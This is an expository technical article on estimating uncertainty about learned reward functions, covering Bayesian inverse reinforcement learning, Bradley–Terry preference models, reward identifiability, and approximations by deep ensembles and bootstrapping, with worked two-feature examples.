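# Estimating uncertainty about learned reward functions with ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout

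## Why data leave many reward functions possible

A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or text, with higher numbers for better ones. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward function is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for considerate driving or helpful answers to questions, so researchers infer it from what people do or say they prefer. A neural network used as the reward function is called a reward model.

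This kind of evidence fits many reward functions. A system that settles on one ignores the others, even where they would lead to quite different behavior. The Bayesian alternative is to keep them all and assign each a probability. The resulting distribution has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for neural networks, so three approximations that require less computation have become common. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Bootstrapping trains each member of such a set on a random resample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a single network and treats the varying outputs as draws from the distribution.

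Reward functions are learned mainly from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration records the situations someone met while doing the task and the actions they took. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two behaviours or texts is better, and inferring a reward function from comparisons is called preference learning.

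Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a demonstration that fits several reward functions. An expert in state s1 keeps choosing an action that leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three states could explain this choice, so they assign a probability to every candidate reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning has also been used for route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving in real traffic, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such applied systems generally learn a single reward function.

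### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write r for a candidate reward function and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D).

P(r) is the prior, the probability of r before seeing any data. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if r were the true reward function. P(r | D) is the posterior, the probability of r after seeing the data. The denominator P(D) is the likelihood averaged over all candidates, weighted by the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

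The prior is a modelling choice. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the task, a normal or Laplace prior (both peak at zero) when most states probably carry little reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states stand out from the rest. They also show that choosing a single reward function can be a special case of the Bayesian approach. If the expert is optimal and the expert's whole policy is known, an earlier algorithm from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior.

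The likelihood needs a model of how people produce the data. For demonstrations the setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks actions with probability

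P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)),

where b runs over all the actions available in s, and β is a number, zero or larger, that expresses how reliably the demonstrator finds the best action. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance. With two actions whose Q* values differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of the choices at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded state–action pairs.

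For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Let τ1 and τ2 be two stretches of behaviour, and let R(τ) be the sum of the rewards along τ (for a text, simply the reward of the text). Then

P(τ1 preferred to τ2 | r) = exp(β R(τ1)) / [exp(β R(τ1)) + exp(β R(τ2))] = σ(β [R(τ1) − R(τ2)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function and β now expresses the reliability of the labeller. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a large gap gives near certainty.

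Both formulas are idealisations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational. Errors in the model of the person cause errors in the learned reward, and computing the posterior more carefully does not correct them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the example of an apparent preference for staying at home that may really reflect childcare or the lack of a bus.

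### The price of an exact answer

Evaluating the likelihood of demonstrations takes a lot of computation, because Q* is the solution of a decision problem under the candidate r, and each new candidate requires solving a new problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which moves between candidates so that the ones it visits come to follow the posterior. It starts from a random reward vector and proposes a neighbouring one. If the current best policy is no longer best under the proposal, the algorithm solves for the new policy, which usually takes only a few steps from the old one. It then moves to the proposal with a probability equal to the proposal's posterior density divided by the current vector's, or with certainty if this ratio exceeds one. P(D), which is hard to compute, cancels in the ratio. For a uniform prior over suitably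 small rewards, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

That is a good guarantee for a grid of a few hundred squares. It is little help when the state is a camera image. For control from images, solving the decision problem for one reward function can take hours or days, according to Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, and MCMC needs a great many evaluations. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round part of the cost by running the calculation backwards. Their sampler proposes Q* values and derives the reward from them:

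r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ · E[max_b Q*(s′,b)],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over where the action might lead. This takes a subtraction and an average, with no planning at all. The method of 2026 keeps the trick but drops the sampling and fits a normal distribution over Q* values instead, which allowed training from raw video-game pixels. It is fast because it is an approximation.

Comparisons avoid the planning problem, because evaluating the Bradley–Terry likelihood only requires adding up the candidate's rewards along each trajectory and taking the difference. The remaining difficulty is the number of parameters. With two unknown weights and a hundred trial values for each, a computer can tabulate the whole posterior in 10,000 evaluations. Ten weights would need 10²⁰ evaluations, and reward models have millions or billions of weights. MCMC does not need the table, but it still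 has to explore a space with that many dimensions, and for neural networks the posterior has many separate peaks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports using MCMC to sample in millions of dimensions on hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. That is too much computation for routine use on reward models. Brown and colleagues made MCMC practical for Atari games by freezing every layer of the network except the last and sampling only the final weights. The resulting posterior leaves out any uncertainty about the features in the frozen layers.

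### What more data cannot settle

Even without both obstacles and with unlimited data, the posterior would not shrink to a single reward function in most settings. If every possible observation has the same probability under one reward function as under another, no amount of data can change their relative probability from what it was in the prior. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward function leave the probabilities of observations the same, for several kinds of data. The three that matter most in practice are adding a constant, changing the scale, and adding potential-based shaping.

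The simplest ambiguity is an added constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every state raises the totals of two equal-length trajectories by the same amount, so the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula does not change. With language models, a comparison is normally between two answers to the same question, so any part of the reward that depends only on the question also cancels. Separately trained reward models can therefore differ by a meaningless offset, which an uncertainty measure would count as disagreement unless it corrected for it. Whether the constant is harmless depends on the task. For example, a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches an exit does best by leaving quickly. If two points are added to every step, it gains one point per step and does best by never leaving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that when episodes vary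 in length, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies, even though the standard preference model gives them identical preference probabilities.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is optimal. It does change how often a noisy demonstrator or labeller errs, but so does changing β. The formulas contain only the product of β and the rewards, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. An analyst who fixes β in advance therefore also fixes the scale of the rewards. At β = 1, if a labeller prefers one option 80% of the time, the reward difference is log 4, or about 1.39. Skalse and colleagues found, surprisingly, that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. A labeller who never errs reveals only the order of the options, but one who errs more often when the options are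 closer in reward also reveals how close they are. This advantage requires knowing the exact form of the noise, which nobody knows for real people.

One can also fix the reward's scale with a constraint. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to one. Even with this constraint, infinitely many reward functions can share the same optimal policy.

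Shaping accounts for much of what is left. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* introduced it in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, the potential, and define a new reward

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel in pairs, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. The first term vanishes as n grows, and the second is the same whatever the agent does from s₀ onwards. Every Q* value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s). In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. In a problem without terminal states, adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential.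 Terminal states break this equivalence because their potential must be zero, which is why the robot at the exit changed its behaviour.

So there are as many indistinguishable reward functions as there are ways of assigning numbers to states. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out the converse for a closely related model in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In that model, two rewards that depend on state and action produce the same behaviour only if they differ by a shaping term. Economists who study sequential choices have long handled this by setting the reward of one "anchor" action in each state to zero, which lets them work out the other rewards from the data. In a classic application to bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. This convention selects one reward function from each set of equivalent ones, but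 it adds no evidence about which one is true.

In theory, comparisons can narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations can. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a labeller with known β compared every possible pair of fragments, including a single step against an empty fragment, the comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. Real data sets are far less complete. Comparing only whole episodes, for example, leaves the reward function uncertain up to potential shaping, provided that the potential is the same at every starting state.

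Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the only goal is good behaviour. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) separate differences in scale and shaping, which never alter the optimal policy, from the many differences that do, though perhaps only in states the expert never visited. Harmless differences can also become harmful when the environment changes. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, a reward of 1 on either side has the same average as a reward of 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so a demonstrator would act identically under both. If the left side is then blocked and the action always leads right, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues show that, when rewards may depend on the next state, this kind of ambiguity leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever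 the new environment's dynamics differ from the old.

### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels themselves and remains however many labels one collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction, which helps in deciding whether to collect more labels. If nobody has compared answers of a certain kind, a few labels might settle which are better. But labellers will keep disagreeing about two answers that are about equally good, so paying for more labels there is a waste of money.

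In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is a fixed unknown number, and chance enters only through the labeller's choice. As *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out, all of the aleatoric uncertainty is then label noise, and any remaining doubt about the reward is epistemic. If a model instead treats the reward itself as noisy, some of the uncertainty about the reward is aleatoric too. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects to this two-way split altogether and finds contradictions in how the field uses it.

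An unknown constant in a learned reward function is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It isn't randomness in the labels, but more labels of the same kind will never reveal it, so its posterior stays exactly as wide as its prior. Calling it epistemic is fair only if "more data" can include other kinds of data, such as demonstrations from a second environment, which do remove some of the ambiguity.

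### A two-feature example

A case small enough to work out by hand shows what a good posterior looks like. Describe each option by two numbers, x1 and x2. For answers to questions, x1 might measure accuracy and x2 politeness. The reward is

r = w1·x1 + w2·x2,

with unknown weights w1 and w2. Each has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and β is 1. There is no constant term, since comparisons could not reveal one.

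The data are ten comparisons. In each, the two options differ by 1 in x1 and not at all in x2, and eight of the ten labels favour the option with the larger x1. The reward difference is then simply w1, and the chance that a label favours the larger x1 is σ(w1). Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

8 log σ(w1) + 2 log σ(−w1) − w1²/8 − w2²/8.

The first two terms come from the labels and the last two from the priors. The peak, or mode, is where the slope in w1 is zero: 8 − 10σ(w1) − w1/4 = 0, which gives w1 ≈ 1.21. Without the prior, the estimate would be log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the prior pulls it towards zero.

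The usual way to estimate the posterior's width is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The curvature in w1 is 10·σ(w1)·(1 − σ(w1)) + 1/4, or about 1.77 from the labels plus 0.25 from the prior. The standard deviation is one over the square root of the total, about 0.70. The exact posterior has a slightly longer tail towards large values. The labels add no curvature in w2, so the curvature is the prior's 1/4 and the standard deviation is still 2.

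If 800 of 1,000 comparisons of the same kind favour the larger x1, the labels contribute a curvature of about 160 and the prior has little effect.

| Data | w1: mode | w1: standard deviation | w2: mode | w2: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 of 10 labels favour larger x1 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0 | 2 |
| 800 of 1,000 labels favour larger x1 | 1.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |

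The narrowing in w1 reflects a reduction in epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is unchanged, so even with w1 known almost exactly, one label in five will still differ from the more likely one. For a new pair that differs by 1 in x2 alone, the predicted chance of either label, averaged over the posterior, is 50% whether there have been ten comparisons or a thousand. It would also be 50% if w2 were known to be exactly zero. A single predicted probability therefore cannot show whether both labels are equally likely or w2 is unknown, but the spread of w2 can.

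Any approximation to the posterior should narrow where data accumulate, as w1 does here at close to the rate in the table, and stay wide where there are none, as w2 does. If it doesn't narrow with data, the method will keep requesting unnecessary labels. Narrowing without data is worse, because the method then reports confidence about options that nobody has compared.

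## Ensembles trained from different starting points

A neural network's weights start as small random numbers, which an optimiser adjusts in many small steps until the network fits the data. Two networks with different starting weights usually finish with different weights, even when trained on identical data. An ensemble uses the difference between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

To build one from comparisons, draw K independent sets of initial weights and train a reward model from each on the full data set. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, here with β = 1:

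L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(y⁺) − r_θ(y⁻)),

where θ stands for the weights, n is the number of comparisons, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and the rejected option in each. The K trained reward functions r_1, …, r_K then count as K equally likely draws from the posterior. For any input x, the reward estimate is their mean and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

r̄(x) = (1/K) Σ_k r_k(x),

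s(x) = √[ (1/(K−1)) Σ_k (r_k(x) − r̄(x))² ].

If five ensemble members give an answer rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0, the reward estimate is their mean, 1.1, and the uncertainty is their sample standard deviation, 0.2. When the reward function is learned from demonstrations, only the training loss changes.

Averaging several networks to improve accuracy was already common when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the same procedure for estimating uncertainty. They found that random initial weights and a random order of the data made the networks different enough. Training each network on a random resample, the subject of the next section, made the results worse. Their networks for predicting a quantity output both a mean μ_k(x) and a noise variance σ_k²(x), and the ensemble's total variance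 is

(1/K) Σ_k σ_k²(x) + (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k(x) − μ̄(x))².

The first term is the average noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is the disagreement between members (epistemic uncertainty). On a toy curve with 20 noisy points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that disagreement alone poorly predicted where new observations would fall. For reward models, the disagreement is usually enough, since the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for noisy labels.

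### The posterior behind the method

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, write down the posterior that the procedure assumes:

q(θ) = (1/K) Σ_k δ(θ − θ_k),

where θ_k are the trained weights of member k and δ puts all the probability on a single point. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that pulls every weight towards zero. This penalty is the negative logarithm of a normal prior with variance 1/λ, apart from a constant, so each trained network sits at a local peak of a genuine posterior.

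The approximation departs from that posterior in two ways. First, it treats each peak as a single point, although many nearby weights fit the data almost as well. Hoffmann and Elster warn that this can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty, and they propose replacing each point with a narrow normal distribution, fitted after training to the last layer's weights. Second, it gives every member the weight 1/K. An exact posterior would weight each peak by the probability it contains, roughly its height times its volume. An ensemble instead weights each peak by how often training ends there, which depends on the distribution of initial weights, the optimiser and the stopping time, so these choices together act as an implicit prior.

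### The two-feature example again

In the example with two unknown weights, the ensemble badly understates the uncertainty in w1. Eight of ten labels favour the option with the larger x1, and the data contain no information about x2. As a function of w1, the training loss has a single minimum at log 4 ≈ 1.39. Every member reaches it from any starting point, so the spread in w1 is zero, whereas the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.70. The spread is also zero with 1,000 labels, so it does not narrow as data accumulate.

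The loss does not depend on w2, so its gradient in that direction is zero and each member keeps its initial w2. The ensemble's uncertainty about w2 therefore comes from the initialization, not the data. If the initial values have a standard deviation of 2, the ensemble matches the posterior's uncertainty about w2 exactly. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, as small initial weights might, the ensemble's uncertainty is a twentieth of the posterior's.

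Weight decay makes the ensemble's uncertainty estimate worse. With the penalty that corresponds to the example's prior, (w1² + w2²)/8, the training objective is exactly the negative log posterior. Every member then converges to the posterior's only peak, at w1 = 1.21 and w2 = 0, so the ensemble has no spread in either direction. Stopping early would preserve some of the spread in w2, but the amount would depend on how long training lasted.

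### Why neural networks do better, and when they don't

Neural networks have non-convex losses with many separate minima, so different starting points can lead to different minima. This is the usual explanation for the success of ensembles, but it is incomplete because different minima can give the same reward function. Suppose the example's reward model used a product of two weights, a·b, in place of w1. The loss would have minima at a = 1, b = 1.39, at a = −2, b = −0.69 and at infinitely many other points. Members would end up far apart but still compute the same reward function, since only the product matters. Swapping two hidden units of a network likewise changes the weights but not the outputs.

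Useful disagreement arises where the data leave the function itself open, and there is an exact account of this for networks with infinitely many units per layer trained on squared error. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the general formula. For one training example, with input x1 and target y1, it reduces to

f(x) = f0(x) − [Θ(x, x1) / Θ(x1, x1)] · (f0(x1) − y1).

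f0 is the network before training, and Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a training step on one input changes the output at another. At x = x1 the ratio is 1, so every member outputs y1 and the spread is zero. At an input so unlike x1 that Θ(x, x1) is zero, training does not change the outputs, so the members keep their initial disagreement. Between these extremes, training usually removes more of the initial disagreement at inputs that are more like the training data. For a linear model, Θ is the dot product of the two feature vectors, which is why comparisons along x1 did not change w2.

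A network can thus be uncertain in the right places, but the amount of uncertainty comes from f0 and can be very small. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) trained an ensemble of small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The target was 0 at ten of the points and 5 at the last. The members fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere, including far outside the data. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) found that an ensemble of 50 networks became uncertain in the gaps between clusters of data in a different one-dimensional problem. Both experiments are tiny, but their results suggest that one has to check in each application whether an ensemble becomes uncertain away from the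 data.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their ensemble method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is right and uses probabilities to express doubt about which one. They argued that an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when none of the candidates is right.

Wilson and Izmailov disagree, arguing that the members share one architecture and fit the same data, so they should converge on one explanation as data accumulate, as a posterior does. They also argue that good predictions averaged over the posterior matter more than a good approximation to the posterior itself. Two sets of weights from the same valley of the loss often give nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little, while a network from another valley may add a lot. Their evidence is the experiment with 50 networks, for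 which they built a near-exact reference from 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC. The ensemble came closer to the reference than variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, here around a single valley. Adding networks kept improving the ensemble's match, whereas extra samples barely helped the variational method. This is good evidence that ensembles can beat a common Bayesian approximation. It doesn't show that their spread has the right size in general, and in the two-feature example, where there is only one valley, the members converge much too early.

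He and colleagues explain that, in the theory of wide networks, the trained members of an ensemble follow a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal), but this process is not the posterior for any Gaussian-process prior of the usual kind. It would be a posterior only if two kernels were multiples of each other. The first describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary together, and the second, Θ, describes how training on one input changes the outputs at others. In a standard network, Θ includes contributions from the weights of every layer, but the first kernel lacks the contributions from the earlier layers.

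Training only the last layer removes the mismatch and makes each member an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit, but the earlier layers then keep their random initial weights. He et al. instead add a fixed random function to each member to supply the missing variance, and they prove that the corrected ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the standard one. These results assume squared error and noiseless targets, so they do not directly apply to reward models trained on comparisons.

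Later work has not settled the dispute. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive ensembles and variational methods from one theory by treating training as a search over probability distributions instead of weights. They also use the theory to derive a new kind of ensemble, whose members interact during training, and prove that it converges to a well-defined optimum. On the other side, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) compares the ensemble's variance with the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process for models with a fixed random first layer. The two differed substantially with 200 random features and six data points. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*,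 also conclude that standard ensembles of infinitely wide networks do not match the Bayesian posterior.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) offers the boldest defence, concluding that ensembles are the only Bayesian neural networks that average over their posterior exactly. Empirical Bayes means estimating the prior from the same data used to compute the posterior. If the prior may take any form, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting parameters, and the posterior is then identical to the prior. In the two-feature example, such a prior would fix w1 at 1.39 and could give w2 any distribution. The ensemble is an exact posterior in this sense, but because the prior has already been fitted to the labels, it doesn't help a user work out how much remains uncertain after ten labels.

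### How many members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members by default. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification data set, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Most of the benefit comes from the first five members, at least for the averaged prediction. Osband and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off similarly when they used ensembles to guide exploration in reinforcement learning.

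Estimating the spread takes more members than estimating the mean. Zanger and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit, the sample variance of K members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, the usual result for normal samples. The standard deviation of five members will therefore fall between 0.35 and 1.67 times its true value in 95% of cases. With 20 members, the range is 0.68 to 1.31. If two unrelated inputs are equally uncertain, five members will give one an estimated standard deviation more than double the other's about a fifth of the time. This matters when ranking comparisons by disagreement to decide which to label next. Adding members reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct systematic error in the spread.

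### Full copies, adapters and heads

The computation and memory needed for each additional member depend on how much of the network it shares with the others. The simplest design trains K complete networks, which takes K times the computation and memory of one. This is practical when the networks are small. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used five networks, each with three layers of 256 units, to learn rewards for simulated walking robots. They trained each network on different random pairs of short fragments from ranked demonstrations. Since the networks' rewards could differ in scale, they divided each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging. They wanted to prevent overfitting, so they used only the mean.

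Storing several full copies of a language model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains a small correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Each member of an adapter ensemble has its own set of corrections and its own final layer that outputs the reward. This saves a great deal of memory, but the corrections change the calculation throughout the network, so scoring one text with K members still takes K passes through the full model.

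The ensemble members that need the least computation are small heads on a shared frozen language model. The model turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and each head computes a reward from it, so the large model runs only once per text. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads, each a network with two layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 2,560 numbers, the 20 heads have about 7 million weights in total. *RewardUQ* also used ensembles of adapters, but with only eight adapters each, and its computing budget limited them to models of up to 4 billion weights. The head ensembles used models of up to 32 billion weights.

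Sharing a frozen model limits what ensemble members can disagree about. If the model gives two answers the same embedding, each head assigns them equal rewards, so adding heads cannot reveal uncertainty about which is better. Later tests show that full copies have a similar problem if they all start from the same pretrained language model. If each head is a single linear layer, the two-feature example applies again, with the embedding in place of x1 and x2. The loss is then convex, unlike with hidden layers, so training removes the spread between heads in every direction where the loss has a unique minimum and leaves the initial spread in directions the data don't cover.

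The shared network can also be trained together with the heads. Zanger and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit such heads behave as independently as separate networks. They call this an artefact of the limit, in which the shared layers learn no features. In real networks the shared layers do learn features, which can make the heads correlated.

### Holding members near their starting points

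Weight decay pulls all members towards the same point, zero. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each member towards its own initial weights by adding to its loss

(λ/d) ‖θ_k − θ_k⁰‖²,

where θ_k⁰ are the initial weights of member k and d is their number. A second term penalises the square of r(y⁺) + r(y⁻), which keeps rewards centred on zero and so stops the arbitrary constant from inflating the standard deviation.

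The first penalty has a Bayesian justification. Osband and colleagues prove that for a linear model with normally distributed noise, an ensemble member trained with this penalty is an exact posterior sample if its initial weights come from the prior, the penalty has the right strength and the targets receive fresh random noise. In the two-feature example, meeting the first two conditions without adding noise keeps the standard deviation of w2 at its correct value of 2. The spread in w1 after ten labels is about 0.25, which is better than zero but far below the correct 0.70. Most of the missing spread would have to come from perturbing the data.

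The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. In Bayes' rule, each label adds a term to the log-likelihood while the prior stays fixed, so the prior's relative weight shrinks as labels accumulate. The loss L(θ) is an average over comparisons, so it does not grow with the number of labels. If λ stays the same as the data set grows, the penalty keeps the same relative weight, and 1,000 labels leave exactly as much spread in w1 as ten.

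| Two-feature example | Spread in w1, 10 labels | Spread in w1, 1,000 labels | Spread in w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Ensemble, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble, weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble, pulled to own start, penalty scaled as a prior | 0.25 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Ensemble, pulled to own start, λ fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

All four ensembles start from weights with a standard deviation of 2.

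In practice people choose λ by trying different values. The search in *RewardUQ* selected λ = 0 for the heads on two of its ten base models, so only the random starting points could keep those members apart. In the exploration tasks of Osband and colleagues, varying the strength of the penalty made little difference. They suggest that the weights are a poor place to express a prior, because there are so many of them and their initial values also determine how well the optimiser works. Starting with larger weights to get a wider prior therefore risks worse training.

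## Resampling the data, and adding a prior

An ensemble whose members all train on the same data can't measure how much its estimate depends on which data were collected. In the two-feature example, every member ended at w1 = 1.39, although ten labels leave w1 quite uncertain and ten others would have given a different estimate. The bootstrap imitates collecting other labels by drawing new data sets from the existing one. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 to find out how much an estimate would vary if someone collected the data again. In *Uncertainty Quantification*, Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) review the methods that grew out of it.

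### One resample for each member

For n comparisons and an ensemble of K reward models, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n comparisons at random from the data, with replacement, so that one comparison may turn up several times and another not at all.
2. Train a reward model on this resample by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Repeat both steps with a fresh draw until there are K reward models.
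4. Take their mean as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

Each ensemble member needs its own resample, drawn once before training starts. Random batches from the full data set don't have the same effect, because over a long run every member trains on the same comparisons. For a data set of n comparisons, a resample leaves out any given comparison with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% when n is large.

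In the two-feature example, the ten comparisons differ only in their labels, so the estimate from a resample depends only on k, the number of its labels that favour the larger x1. This number follows a binomial distribution with ten draws and probability 0.8, and the estimate is log(k/(10 − k)). About 30% of resamples have k = 8 and give the original estimate of 1.39. Another 27% have k = 9 and give 2.20, and 20% have k = 7 and give 0.85. The plain ensemble lacked this spread, which narrows as it should with more data. With 1,000 labels, its standard deviation is 0.08, the same as the posterior's.

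With ten labels, a resample has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of containing no dissenting label. The loss then keeps falling as w1 grows, so it has no minimum and the estimate diverges. A real training run stops at a finite value, but that value depends on the number of steps, not on the labels. In an ensemble of five, the chance that this happens to at least one member is 43%. The estimates from the remaining resamples have a standard deviation of 0.66, which looks about right, but discarding the others removes the members with the largest rewards. The same problem can occur in a large data set if only a handful of its comparisons bear on the feature in question.

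### Weights in place of draws

Drawing a comparison twice has the same effect as doubling its term in the loss. Member k of a bootstrapped ensemble therefore minimises

L_k(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i c_i log σ(r_θ(y_i⁺) − r_θ(y_i⁻)),

where c_i counts how often comparison i came up. The counts have mean 1 and a variance just below 1. Other random weights with the same mean and variance give the same spread in large samples, and some behave better in small ones.

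*The Bayesian Bootstrap* (Rubin, 1981) uses continuous weights. Each comparison's weight is a draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1, divided by the average of all the draws. No weight is ever zero, so no member loses a comparison and every estimate in the example is finite. The share of the total weight that falls on the eight favourable labels follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, and each member's estimate of w1 is the log-odds of that share. The estimates therefore follow exactly the posterior of w1 under a flat prior, and this match holds for any number of labels. Their standard deviation is 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the exact posterior under the example's own prior, which makes very large values of w1 less likely (the 0.70 given earlier came from the normal approximation).

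A cruder scheme gives each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 by coin toss. Osband and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning because it doesn't require knowing n in advance, which suits data that arrive one at a time. In the example it does worse than Efron's draws, because each member has a 1 in 4 chance of losing both dissenting labels. On average, the fitted rewards of a quarter of the members therefore diverge to infinity.

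Dropping less data makes the estimates vary too little. If each comparison is kept with probability 0.9, with weight 1/0.9 if kept and 0 if dropped, the mean weight is still 1, but the variance is only 1/9, and the standard deviation of the resulting estimates is a third of what it should be. Lopes and colleagues derive a formula for how too little variance affects interval estimates. By that formula, a nominal 95% interval with a ninth of the correct variance contains the truth only about half the time.

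Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, use a parametric bootstrap to avoid losing data. It keeps the inputs and simulates new outputs from the fitted model. For comparisons, it would keep every pair and draw a new label for each from the predicted probability. In the example, k would have the same binomial distribution as before, so the 11% of runaway members would remain.

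Newton and Raftery were the first to use random weights to approximate the posterior of a parametric model, with their weighted likelihood bootstrap of 1994. The method repeatedly maximises a randomly weighted likelihood and treats the solutions as approximate posterior draws. An optional last step resamples them with probabilities that depend on the prior and on how well each solution fits the original data. When Lopes and colleagues used the version with this step to estimate the mean of skewed data, its 95% intervals contained the true mean in 71% of trials with 20 observations and in only 11% with 1,000. The step has another weakness for reward learning. It can only choose among solutions the bootstrap has already produced, so if they all have w2 = 0, every resampled solution will too.

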